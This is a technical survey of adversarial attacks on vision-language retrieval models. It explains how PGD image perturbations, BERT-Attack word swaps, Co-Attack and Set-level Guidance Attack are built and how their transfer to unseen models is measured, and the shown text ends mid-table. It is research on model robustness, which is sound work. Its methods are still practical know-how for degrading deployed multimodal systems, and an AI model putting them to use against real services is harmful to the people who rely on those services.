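# Set-level and cross-modal guidance attacks on vision-language pretraining models

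## Vision-language models, retrieval and how attacks on them are measured

Vision-language pretraining (VLP) models are neural networks that learn to relate images and text from large numbers of captioned images. Given an image and a sentence, such a model returns a score for how well the two match. That score is enough to search for images with a written query or to pick the right caption for an image. Small, deliberate changes to the image, the sentence or both can make the score badly wrong.

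Some of these changes also work on models the attacker has never had access to, which researchers call transfer. Cross-modal guidance attacks aim for transfer by using the text to guide the change to the image and the image to guide the change to the text. Set-level attacks guide these changes with several captions and several resized copies of the image at once. Nearly all the research on these attacks uses the same few models, two datasets and one way of counting success.

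### How the models match a picture with a sentence

The simplest of the models is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two separate networks, an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and the two kinds of vector have the same length, so one can compare them directly. If an image $v$ has the embedding $a=f_I(v)$ and a text $t$ has the embedding $b=f_T(t)$, their score is the cosine of the angle between $a$ and $b$:

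$$s(v,t)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ true pairs, raises their cosines and lowers those of the $N^2-N$ wrong pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 true pairs, so each step also used roughly a billion wrong ones.

CLIP performs retrieval by ranking candidates by their cosine similarity to the query. In text retrieval (TR), the query is an image and the candidates are captions. In image retrieval (IR), the query is a caption and the candidates are images.

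Separate image and text encoders can miss finer relations between a sentence and a scene. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced ALBEF, which adds a multimodal encoder. This third network takes the outputs of the other two and combines information from the words and parts of the image layer by layer, producing one joint embedding of the pair. ALBEF's separate encoders are trained with a contrastive objective much like CLIP's. The multimodal encoder is trained to predict masked words in a caption using the image, and to classify a pair as matched or unmatched.

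That last ability improves ALBEF's ranking but takes more computation. Running the multimodal encoder on every combination of 1,000 images and 5,000 captions would take five million passes. ALBEF instead computes cosine similarity, which is much faster, for all pairs, keeps the top $k$ candidates for each query, and reranks only those by the matching score. With $k=128$, text retrieval for 1,000 images needs 128,000 passes. On the Flickr30k dataset, Li and colleagues found that reranking raised average recall from 97.30% to 98.57% for text retrieval and from 90.95% to 93.99% for image retrieval. An attacker can therefore break a match either by pushing the correct answer out of the top $k$ or by lowering its matching score.

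*Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2022) introduced TCL, which keeps ALBEF's arrangement of encoders but changes the training objective. Yang and colleagues were concerned that pulling images towards captions does nothing to keep similar images near one another, so they added a term that pulls together two altered versions of the same image, and a similar term for text. Another term ties the embedding of the whole input to those of its patches or words. As in ALBEF, retrieval first shortlists candidates and then reranks them.

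The names "fused" and "aligned" for these two designs come from *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022). Fused models, such as ALBEF and TCL, have a multimodal encoder, while aligned models, such as CLIP, have only the separate encoders. Attack papers usually include two versions of CLIP with different image encoders. CLIP-ViT uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. CLIP-CNN uses ResNet-101, an older convolutional design that slides small filters across the picture.

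| Model | Type | Image encoder | Input size in attack tests | Source of the final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | fused | ViT-B/16 | 384 × 384 | matching score on a shortlist |
| TCL | fused | ViT-B/16 | 384 × 384 | matching score on a shortlist |
| CLIP-ViT | aligned | ViT-B/16 | 224 × 224 | cosine similarity |
| CLIP-CNN | aligned | ResNet-101 | 224 × 224 | cosine similarity |

An adversarial image made on ALBEF has to be shrunk to fit CLIP's smaller input size, so the attack transfers only if it still works after the resizing.

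A fifth model, BLIP, can also generate text. In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained it to work in three modes that share most of their parameters. The first encodes image and text separately, as CLIP does. The second processes them together and predicts whether they match, and the third generates a caption for an image word by word. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, treats BLIP as the standard example of a design in which one learned representation serves both retrieval and text generation. Attack researchers mostly use BLIP as a target, for retrieval and for captioning.

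### Changing the pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The usual formal treatment comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which first defines a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes. For images, each pixel value may usually change by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker then looks for the change in $\mathcal{S}$ that maximizes the model's loss $L$.

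Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look. Starting from the clean image $x$, it repeats one update:

$$x^{j+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{j}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same small step $\alpha$, up or down. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has strayed outside the permitted range. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

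In image classification, $L$ measures the error on the correct label. In retrieval, the correct match for an image is a sentence rather than a class label, so these attacks mostly use the negative cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings as the loss. Each step then moves the image's embedding further from the caption's.

An attacker can choose which of a fused model's embeddings to target. Zhang and colleagues compared the options on ALBEF by changing images alone. When they used the embeddings of all the patches or tokens, the results were about the same: attacking the image encoder broke 59.2% of text-retrieval matches on Flickr30k, and attacking the multimodal encoder broke 60.0%. When they used only the one vector that summarises the input, attacking the image encoder was much more effective, breaking 48.7% of matches compared with 20.5% for the multimodal encoder. Later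 methods can therefore target the separate encoders, which every model in the table has, and lose little effectiveness on fused models.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them is in the white-box setting. In the transfer setting, the attacker has no direct access to the target model, so they compute the attack on a different model, the surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. In the transfer tests described here, the attacker cannot even query the target and adjust the attack based on its outputs.

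### Changing the words

PGD cannot edit a sentence because it works by making small numerical changes. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but the word "dog" cannot be changed slightly, and the gradient does not identify a replacement. Multimodal attacks take their text component from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, to search for damaging substitutions. The method has three steps.

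1. Find the influential word. BERT-Attack hides each word in turn and measures how much the target's score for the correct label drops. If $o_y(S)$ is that score for the sentence $S$, and $S_{\backslash w}$ is the sentence with word $w$ hidden, the importance of $w$ is $o_y(S)-o_y(S_{\backslash w})$.
2. Propose substitutes. BERT reads the sentence and lists the words it finds most likely at that position. The original word stays visible while it does so. With "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would have no reason to prefer "cat" to "dog", and its proposals would drift from the original meaning.
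3. Keep the most damaging substitute. The attack tries the candidates one at a time and retains the one that hurts the model most.

This works very well on text classifiers. Li and colleagues cut a BERT film-review classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words on average.

The version used against VLP models differs slightly because there is again no label to score. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual adaptation in *On Success and Simplicity*. Step one blanks out each word of the caption in turn and picks the word whose absence shifts the caption's embedding most. The shift is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Step three keeps the substitute that increases the attack's loss most. In the simplest case, this is the substitute that most reduces the caption's cosine similarity with the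 image.

The original method filtered out antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers, and its evaluation screened out altered texts whose meaning had changed too much. Ren and colleagues point out that the multimodal attacks restrict only the number of replaced words. A substitute may therefore make a caption describe something else, and in a short caption one word can be a sizeable part of the content.

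### What the attacker controls

The standard attacker changes both the image and its caption. In text retrieval, this means altering the query image and the captions the model searches. In image retrieval, it means altering the text query and the stored image it should match. This assumes a lot of access, since someone who uploads an image to a search service can rarely change the service's index as well.

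The attacker also knows which caption belongs to which image and has full access to a surrogate model, but has no access to the target's weights, gradients or outputs. Most later papers copied the test settings of *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *Set-level Guidance Attack* reports its main results for changing both the query and the stored item, but also includes results for changing only one of them.

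### Test conditions and the success rate

Attack papers test on two collections of everyday photographs, Flickr30k and MSCOCO. Flickr30k has 31,783 images with five captions each, or around 158,000 captions in all (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015, *Flickr30k Entities*). MSCOCO has 123,287 images with about five captions each. The customary test portions are 1,000 images and 5,000 captions from Flickr30k, and 5,000 images and 25,000 captions from MSCOCO.

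The attack may make only small changes to the image and the text. Each pixel channel may move by at most 2/255, or two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. PGD runs for ten steps of 0.5/255. A value that moves the same way every time reaches the limit after four steps, so the remaining six revise the pattern within the limit. In the text, BERT-Attack may replace one word, using a list of ten candidates. Zhang and colleagues had already used the same pixel limit, number of steps and one-word limit in 2022, but with a different step size. Some later papers add tests at 8/255 and 16/255.

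The measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR) at R@k, where R@k stands for recall within the top $k$ results. Ren and colleagues define it as the share of originally correct matches that no longer rank in the top $k$ after the attack:

$$\text{ASR at R@}k=\frac{\text{matches inside the top }k\text{ before the attack and outside it afterwards}}{\text{matches inside the top }k\text{ before the attack}}$$

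Suppose a model answers 1,000 image queries and ranks a correct caption first for 940 of them. After the attack, it still does so for 517 of those 940. The attack has broken 423 matches, so the ASR at R@1 is 423/940, or 45%. This calculation excludes the 60 queries that the model got wrong before the attack. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would credit the attack with those 60 as well and give a rate of 483/1,000, or 48.3%.

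For R@10, suppose the model returned a correct caption in its first ten results for 995 queries, and the attack leaves none in the first ten for 199 of them. The ASR at R@10 is 199/995, or 20%. This is lower than the ASR at R@1 because moving the correct caption from first place to fourth counts as a success at R@1 but not at R@10.

Excluding queries that the model gets wrong before the attack is fair, but it makes the base of the percentage vary, sometimes by a lot. In the ALBEF paper, the version pretrained on 4 million images ranked the correct image first for 82.8% of Flickr30k captions but only 56.8% of MSCOCO captions. About 43% of the MSCOCO image-retrieval queries would therefore be excluded from the R@1 count.

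Attack success rates also differ between text and image retrieval because an image query has five correct captions, while a caption query has only one correct image. To succeed in text retrieval, an attack has to push all five captions out of the top results. When Lu and colleagues used PGD to craft adversarial images on ALBEF and tested them on TCL with Flickr30k, the R@1 success rate was 3.06% for text retrieval and 6.79% for image retrieval.

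Results also depend on the dataset. Ren and colleagues repeated that test and got 3.69% for text retrieval on Flickr30k but 10.19% on MSCOCO, probably because a collection five times as large has more wrong captions that could rank first. Their Flickr30k figure is 0.6 points higher than the one from 2023, and the gap between the two papers is wider on ALBEF itself, 57.04% against 52.45%, so small differences between methods from different papers deserve little weight.

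Attacks succeed much less often when transferred to another model than in the white-box setting. PGD images made on ALBEF broke 52.45% of its text-retrieval matches at R@1 and 30% at R@10, but only 3.06% and 0.1% of TCL's. TCL has the same architecture and pretraining datasets as ALBEF, so the difference in training objective and resulting weights was enough to make an attack on images alone almost ineffective against TCL.

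## Coordinating one image change with one word change

An attack on images alone hardly affects TCL, so the obvious next step is to alter the caption as well. The simplest way is to run PGD on the image and BERT-Attack on the caption independently. Later papers call this combination Sep-Attack, for "separate".

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues argued that an image change and a word change computed separately can work against each other, so an attacker should compute them together. Their method is Co-Attack, short for Collaborative Multimodal Adversarial Attack. Their evidence came only from white-box attacks, and nobody tested whether coordination helps on unseen models until 2023.

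### When two changes cancel

Zhang and colleagues start with an example from visual entailment, a task in which the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Altering only the image changed ALBEF's answer from entailment to contradiction. When they also altered the sentence, independently of the image, the attack failed, which they call a "1+1<1" effect.

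In retrieval tests, this usually does not happen. The table gives their R@1 success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k. The last column gives the rates when the two changes are computed separately.

| Model and embedding attacked | Text only (%) | Image only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, separate encoders, summary vector | 10.1 | 48.7 | 64.8 |
| ALBEF, separate encoders, all vectors | 7.3 | 59.2 | 66.4 |
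| ALBEF, multimodal encoder, summary vector | 13.7 | 20.5 | 35.9 |
| ALBEF, multimodal encoder, all vectors | 7.7 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| CLIP-ViT | 19.6 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| CLIP-CNN | 18.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 |

In every row, changing both the image and the text breaks more matches than changing either alone, even without coordination. With ALBEF's summary vectors, it breaks more matches than the two single attacks added together. The two changes therefore cancel each other out for only some image-text pairs, and coordination can only help by preventing this or by making changes that already work together reinforce each other more.

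As with image-only attacks, whether the attack targets the separate (unimodal) encoders or the multimodal encoder matters little for retrieval when it uses all the vectors. The choice matters more for visual entailment, where ALBEF bases its answer on the multimodal encoder's output. On that task, changing the image and text separately succeeded 52.7% of the time when the attack targeted the multimodal embedding and 39.5% when it targeted the unimodal ones.

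### The two Co-Attack objectives

Co-Attack changes the text first because it is easier to adapt an image to an already altered caption with PGD than to search a list of possible words for the one that works best with an image change. BERT-Attack therefore picks its word before an altered image exists, so the word choice cannot take the image change into account.

Write $v$ and $t$ for the clean image and caption, $v'$ and $t'$ for the altered ones, and $f_M(v,t)$ for a fused model's multimodal embedding of a pair. $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two embeddings. For fused models, PGD then looks for the image that maximizes

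$$L\big(f_M(v',t'),\,f_M(v,t')\big)+\alpha\,L\big(f_M(v',t'),\,f_M(v,t)\big)$$

Both parts compare the altered image and caption with another pair. The first uses the clean image with the altered caption, which isolates what the image change adds once the new word is in place. The second uses the original pair, which measures the combined effect of both changes. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much that combined effect counts.

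An aligned model such as CLIP has no multimodal embedding, so the objective becomes

$$L\big(f_I(v'),\,f_I(v)\big)+\alpha\,L\big(f_I(v'),\,f_T(t')\big)$$

The first term pushes the image's embedding away from its original position, as a separate image attack would. The second pushes it away from the altered caption's embedding, and is the only term through which the text influences the image. Setting $\alpha$ to zero therefore reduces Co-Attack on CLIP to a separate attack. Zhang and colleagues tested integer values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 5. Attack success rose once $\alpha$ was above zero and changed little from 1 upwards, and they chose 3.

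They also measured the angle between the shift that the image change causes and the shift that the word change causes. In a fused model, both move the same joint embedding. If the shifts are $a$ and $b$, with an angle $\beta$ between them, and they simply add, the total shift has length

$$\sqrt{|a|^2+|b|^2+2|a||b|\cos\beta}$$

Two equal shifts in the same direction double the effect, but when the angle between them is more than 120 degrees, their sum is shorter than either shift alone. On a visual entailment dataset, attacking the image and text separately produced angles anywhere from 0 to 180 degrees, while most of Co-Attack's angles were below 90.

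For aligned models, the attacker instead wants a larger angle between the two shifts, because the image and caption have separate embeddings that start close together and the attack aims to drive them apart. Co-Attack increased the measured angles.

### What coordination gained on the attacked model

The clearest gain was on CLIP-ViT. For text retrieval on Flickr30k, Co-Attack raised the R@1 success rate from 64.0% for the separate attack to 73.8%, and the R@10 rate from 52.9% to 74.9%. (Later papers report over 90% at R@1 for the same attack. The 2022 rates for 1,000 query images all fall on whole tenths of a percent, which suggests that the authors divided by all the queries, including those CLIP already got wrong.)

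The gain on ALBEF was smaller, from 65.7% to 70.6%, and on MSCOCO text retrieval Co-Attack did slightly worse than the separate attack (58.8% against 60.5%). An image-only attack using several scaled copies of the image reached 70.2% on ALBEF with Flickr30k, almost matching Co-Attack.

Visual entailment gives better evidence that the image and word changes can cancel each other. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF's final outputs on this task, an image-only PGD attack succeeded 77.3% of the time, separate changes to both inputs 70.6%, and Co-Attack 79.3%. The three attacks ranked in the same order on TCL. Adding an uncoordinated word change apparently lowered the success rate on average, and coordinating the two changes raised it above the image-only rate. The attacks may use different loss functions, though, so the word change might not account for the whole drop.

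*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) is another early joint attack. The attacker has a public pretrained model and wants to fool a version that someone else has fine-tuned for a particular task. The attacker can query the fine-tuned model but cannot see its weights. VLATTACK alters the image first and stops if the model's answer changes. If not, it tries altered sentences with the clean image. If those also fail, it goes through the altered sentences one by one, using each to guide further changes to the image.

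VLATTACK succeeded 78.1% of the time on visual question answering with the ViLT model, compared with 35.1% for Co-Attack. Its image attack alone reached 65.2%, so most of that lead came from a better image loss, which disturbs the features in every block of the network. Yin and colleagues tested the joint step separately by replacing it with a simple trial of each altered sentence alongside the finished image. The full method did better, which supports coordinating the two changes, but the target model was derived from the surrogate and the attacker could query it.

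### The first transfer test

Lu and colleagues tested Co-Attack and Sep-Attack on models the attacker had not used. When computed on ALBEF, Co-Attack broke 77.16% of ALBEF's text-retrieval matches on Flickr30k but only 15.21% of TCL's. Sep-Attack broke fewer of ALBEF's matches (65.69%) but slightly more of TCL's (17.60%). It also broke more of CLIP-ViT's matches, 31.17% compared with 23.60% for Co-Attack.

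They concluded that one image-caption pair gives too little guidance. The attack moves the image away from one caption in a way that depends on how the surrogate matches pictures with text, and another model arranges its embeddings differently. This would be a case of overfitting to the surrogate.

Their appendix suggests that Co-Attack's weaker word change also explains at least part of the gap. Without any image change, Co-Attack's word change broke only 20.98% of CLIP-ViT's matches, while BERT-Attack's broke 29.33%, more than the complete Co-Attack. Coordinating the image with the word cannot have caused this weakness, because Co-Attack picks the word before it alters the image.

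The choice of embedding explains some of the difference. Lu and colleagues ran Co-Attack on ALBEF's multimodal embeddings, whereas their main Sep-Attack results used the separate encoders. But a separate text attack on the multimodal embeddings still broke about 27% of CLIP-ViT's matches, so something else in the text step must also have differed. With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, where both attacks use the same embeddings, Co-Attack transferred slightly better than Sep-Attack to all three other models.

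### Borrowing from image classification

Researchers who attack image classifiers already had ways to improve transfer, and Lu and colleagues added two of them to both attacks. Momentum makes each PGD step follow a running sum of past gradients, so that one unusual gradient has less influence. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the attack does not depend on one exact pixel layout. These are the R@1 text-retrieval rates for attacks computed on ALBEF:

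| Attack | ALBEF, white-box (%) | TCL (%) | CLIP-ViT (%) | CLIP-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 |
| Sep-Attack + momentum | 58.81 | 16.02 | 23.07 | 26.56 |
| Sep-Attack + input diversity | 56.41 | 16.75 | 24.17 | 25.54 |
| Co-Attack | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 | 25.12 |
| Co-Attack + momentum | 64.86 | 25.40 | 24.91 | 26.31 |
| Co-Attack + input diversity | 47.03 | 22.23 | 25.64 | 26.95 |

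Momentum improved Co-Attack by a useful ten points on TCL, which shares ALBEF's architecture. Both additions improved it by only one or two points on the two CLIP models. They weakened it by 12 and 30 points on ALBEF itself, and they weakened Sep-Attack on every model.

The Sep-Attack rows are odd, however. The word change alone broke 29.33% of CLIP-ViT's matches, but the combined attack with momentum broke only 23.07%, even though momentum affects only the image. The new image changes may have partly undone the effect of the word changes, but it seems more likely that these runs used weaker word changes. If so, the drop is weak evidence about momentum.

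*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why momentum does not solve the problem. PGD takes fixed, sign-based steps. Relative to the gradient $g$, their effective size is $\alpha/|g|$, which grows as the attack nears a peak and makes it overshoot. Momentum smooths the direction but does not shrink the steps. In a transfer test between image classifiers, the success rate of a basic sign-based attack fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty. Tao and colleagues therefore keep each pixel's effective step size from growing. They also point out that Co-Attack and its main successors all kept PGD.

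### The 2026 reruns

Ren and colleagues reran Sep-Attack and Co-Attack with the same limits on image and text changes as in 2023. The results for Sep-Attack barely changed, but those for Co-Attack changed a lot when ALBEF was the surrogate, as the R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k show.

| Surrogate → target | Sep-Attack, 2023 (%) | Co-Attack, 2023 (%) | Sep-Attack, 2026 (%) | Co-Attack, 2026 (%) |
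|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → ALBEF (white-box) | 65.69 | 77.16 | 69.45 | 69.86 |
| ALBEF → TCL | 17.60 | 15.21 | 18.55 | 18.65 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 31.17 | 23.60 | 29.82 | 29.57 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-ViT (white-box) | 79.75 | 93.25 | 78.65 | 91.66 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 30.78 | 32.52 | 30.91 | 32.95 |

Co-Attack's deficit in transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT shrank from more than seven points to a quarter of a point, or about two query images, and its white-box advantage on ALBEF disappeared. Both changes make sense if Ren and colleagues ran Co-Attack on ALBEF's separate encoders, where they define the embeddings for their own attack. Co-Attack would then use the same word changes as Sep-Attack and differ only in the image. The two papers agree closely on CLIP, which has no multimodal encoder to choose.

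The reruns remove the best evidence that coordination harms transfer, but the gain from coordination is only about two points between the CLIP models and practically nothing when the attack is computed on ALBEF. The main complaint of Lu and colleagues still holds, because an attack that breaks 70% of ALBEF's matches but only 19% of TCL's transfers badly. In the same reruns, the word change alone broke 29.20% of CLIP-ViT's matches, and adding an image change computed on ALBEF, coordinated or not, raised that by less than one point.

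Researchers still came to believe that joint computation improves transfer. *SA-Attack* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2023) stated that Co-Attack transfers better than Sep-Attack because it accounts for the interaction between image and text, although the ALBEF results published earlier that year suggested the opposite. Tao and colleagues still describe collaborative changes as necessary. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) also reuses an old baseline, reprinting the 2023 Sep-Attack figures unchanged.

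These results don't rule out a larger benefit from richer coordination. Co-Attack guides each image with a single altered caption, and the Set-level Guidance Attack uses several captions and several image sizes instead.

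## Guiding the image away from several captions at several scales

Each image in Flickr30k has five captions, but Co-Attack uses only one of them to decide how to change the image. Lu and colleagues found that the altered image often still matches one of the other four captions on a model the attacker has not used. Their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore pushes the image away from all its captions at once, using copies of the image at five sizes. With ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA broke 45.42% of TCL's text-retrieval matches, three times as many as Co-Attack, but it gained much less against CLIP.

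### Captions that still match on the target

Lu and colleagues define two events for an image that the attacker has altered using the pair $(v,t)$:

- Event A: on the surrogate, the altered image matches none of its captions.
- Event B: on the target, the altered image matches at least one of its captions other than $t$.

Event A means the attack worked on the surrogate, and Event B means it did not fully transfer. The table shows how often each happened on Flickr30k with ALBEF as the surrogate. The Event B rates cover only images for which Event A held.

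| Attack | Event A, ALBEF (%) | Event B, TCL (%) | Event B, CLIP-ViT (%) | Event B, CLIP-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 74.60 | 46.78 | 41.69 | 41.82 |
| Co-Attack | 80.60 | 50.50 | 40.82 | 42.93 |
| SGA | 97.20 | 28.91 | 34.67 | 38.58 |

Co-Attack separated about 81% of the images from all their captions on ALBEF, but half of those images matched another of their captions on TCL. SGA cut that share to 28.91%. On the CLIP models, SGA improved on Co-Attack by only four to six points.

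The captions' ranks on ALBEF suggest how this happens. Lu and colleagues ranked all 5,000 captions by how well they matched each altered image. After Sep-Attack or Co-Attack, the lowest-ranked of an image's own captions fell to around 2,200 to 2,400, but the highest-ranked was still at around 600. That is low enough for the attack to clearly succeed on ALBEF. However, on a model that arranges its embeddings differently, this caption has the fewest places to climb to return to the top.

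When Co-Attack separated an image from the single caption $t$ on ALBEF, the two also failed to match on TCL 40.51% of the time. Text retrieval requires the attack to displace all five captions, and Co-Attack's success rate on TCL was then only 15.21%. For SGA the two rates are 54.38% and 45.42%. The gap between displacing one caption and displacing all five shrinks from 25 points to 9, as one would expect if the neglected captions were the problem, though the gaps are approximate because the two rates have slightly different bases. On CLIP-ViT, the gap shrinks only from 16 points to 13.

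The Event B rates are weaker evidence for this diagnosis. Four of an image's five captions count towards Event B. If an attack barely moved the image on TCL, and each of the five was equally likely to rank first, the top caption would be one of those four 80% of the time. An attack that was too weak on TCL would therefore also produce a high Event B rate. Lu and colleagues' ablations also weaken the diagnosis, since SGA still reached 40.04% on TCL with a single caption. Neglected captions probably explain some of Co-Attack's failures, but not most of SGA's lead.

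### The three stages

SGA alters the text, then the image, then the text again. It starts with a clean image $v$ and its captions $t_1,\dots,t_M$, where $M$ is about five. As before, $s(v,t)$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and a caption. On ALBEF and TCL, SGA takes these embeddings from the separate encoders and does not use the multimodal encoder.

In the first stage, BERT-Attack changes one word in each caption so that the caption moves away from the clean image:

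$$t_i'=\underset{\tilde t\,\in\,B[t_i,\epsilon_t]}{\arg\max}\;-s(v,\tilde t)$$

Here $B[t_i,\epsilon_t]$ contains every caption that differs from $t_i$ by at most $\epsilon_t$ words, and $\epsilon_t$ is 1.

In the second stage, PGD changes the image so that it moves away from all the altered captions together. SGA resizes the image by five factors $r_j$ (0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50) and measures every copy against every caption. With $g(\tilde v,r_j)$ as the resized copy, the objective is

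$$v'=\underset{\tilde v\,\in\,B[v,\epsilon_v]}{\arg\max}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{5}s\big(g(\tilde v,r_j),\,t_i'\big)$$

ALBEF's input is 384 pixels wide, so its copies range from 192 to 576 pixels. A model usually recognises the same picture at different sizes, so the copies should still match the captions. A pixel pattern that works only at one size will fail on most of the copies, so the sum favours patterns that still work after resizing. That should help when an image made on ALBEF has to shrink to fit CLIP's input.

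SGA also adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each copy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 of the usual 255 levels, far more than the two levels by which the attacker may change the image. The noise does not break this limit because it appears only in the temporary copies.

Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) write out a single step of this stage in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*. SGA makes resized copies of the current adversarial image, adds up their losses and takes one PGD step on the total. It then repeats the process with the updated image. With five copies per step, ten steps take 50 passes through the image encoder instead of 10.

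In the third stage, BERT-Attack goes back to the clean caption $t$ and looks for the word change that moves it furthest from the altered image:

$$t'=\underset{\tilde t\,\in\,B[t,\epsilon_t]}{\arg\max}\;-s(v',\tilde t)$$

SGA uses the word changes from the first stage only to guide the image and then discards them, so the final caption still differs from the original by only one word. Unlike Co-Attack, SGA takes the image change into account when choosing the final word. According to Ren and colleagues, SGA introduced this three-stage pipeline and later attacks have mostly kept it, although it is disputed whether the last stage helps on unseen models.

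### What the sum over captions does

The image objective appears to make 25 separate comparisons, one for each caption and scale. Let $a_i$ be the embedding of the altered caption $t_i'$ and $b_j$ the embedding of the copy at scale $r_j$, both scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity is then just a dot product, and the double sum factors:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{5}a_i\cdot b_j=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5}b_j\Big)$$

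The captions therefore affect the image only through their sum. The length of the sum does not matter, because multiplying the objective by a positive number does not change the sign of any gradient entry. In effect, SGA pushes the image away from the average caption.

The attacker can compute the caption sum once and reuse it, but every change to the pixels changes the image embeddings at all five scales, and each scale has its own gradient.

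*A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) derives the direction in which the loss of a related method, the Feature Guidance Attack, moves the image embedding. One part of that direction points away from the matching captions and gives each of them the same weight, so it too depends only on their sum. Another part, which SGA lacks, pulls the image towards captions of other images, with more weight on the closer ones.

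An example in three dimensions shows why averaging can help. Take an image $b$ with two captions, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$c_1=(0.940,\,0.342,\,0)\qquad c_2=(0.940,\,-0.342,\,0)\qquad b=(0.985,\,0,\,0.174)$$

All three vectors have length 1, and the image has a similarity of 0.925 with each caption. Suppose the pixel limit lets the attacker rotate the image's embedding by 40 degrees.

If the attack uses only $c_1$, it rotates the image directly away from $c_1$, and their similarity drops to about 0.47. Much of the movement is sideways, towards the side where $c_2$ lies, so the similarity with $c_2$ drops only to 0.86. If the attack uses both captions, the sideways parts cancel in their sum, $(1.880,\,0,\,0)$, and the image moves away from what the captions have in common. Both similarities then drop to 0.60.

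Suppose a wrong caption has a similarity of 0.75 with the altered image. When the attack uses only one caption, the wrong caption ranks below $c_2$, so the model still returns a correct caption and the attack fails. The wrong caption ranks first only when the attack uses both captions.

The attack can also fail to transfer in this example. Suppose the pixel change rotates the image's embedding by 60 degrees on the surrogate but only 40 degrees, in the same direction, on the target. The wrong caption again has a similarity of 0.75.

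| Captions used | Model | Rotation | Similarity with $c_1$ | Similarity with $c_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | surrogate | 60° | 0.13 | 0.67 | wrong caption |
| $c_1$ | target | 40° | 0.47 | 0.86 | $c_2$ |
| $c_1$ and $c_2$ | surrogate | 60° | 0.32 | 0.32 | wrong caption |
| $c_1$ and $c_2$ | target | 40° | 0.60 | 0.60 | wrong caption |

If the attack guides the image away from $c_1$ alone, it succeeds on the surrogate but fails on the target because the image matches $c_2$ again. Using both captions gives the attack enough margin to still succeed on the target, where its effect is weaker.

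Averaging can also leave the image close to a caption that differs from the rest. Suppose four of an image's five captions have the vector $c_1$ and the fifth has the vector $c_2$. The sum leans towards $c_1$, and rotating the image 40 degrees away from it gives similarities of 0.47 with the four and 0.82 with the fifth. The wrong caption, at 0.75, again ranks below a correct one. Success at R@1 depends on the correct caption closest to the image, whereas SGA's objective measures only the total. SGA should therefore work best when an image's captions are spread evenly around a shared meaning.

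### The retrieval results of 2023

Lu and colleagues tested SGA on all four models, within the usual limits on pixel and word changes. The attack broke at least 97% of text-retrieval matches on whichever model they used to compute it. The table gives the R@1 rates for text retrieval on the other models, using Flickr30k. The word-only column shows BERT-Attack with no image change.

| Surrogate → target | Word only (%) | Co-Attack (%) | SGA (%) |
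|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 12.64 | 15.21 | 45.42 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 11.89 | 23.15 | 48.91 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 30.40 | 32.52 | 38.76 |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | 27.12 | 28.79 | 31.24 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 29.33 | 23.60 | 33.38 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 32.69 | 25.12 | 34.93 |
| TCL → CLIP-ViT | 29.69 | 27.85 | 33.87 |
| TCL → CLIP-CNN | 33.46 | 30.74 | 37.74 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 9.59 | 10.57 | 13.40 |
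| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 11.80 | 11.94 | 16.23 |
| CLIP-CNN → ALBEF | 8.86 | 8.79 | 11.42 |
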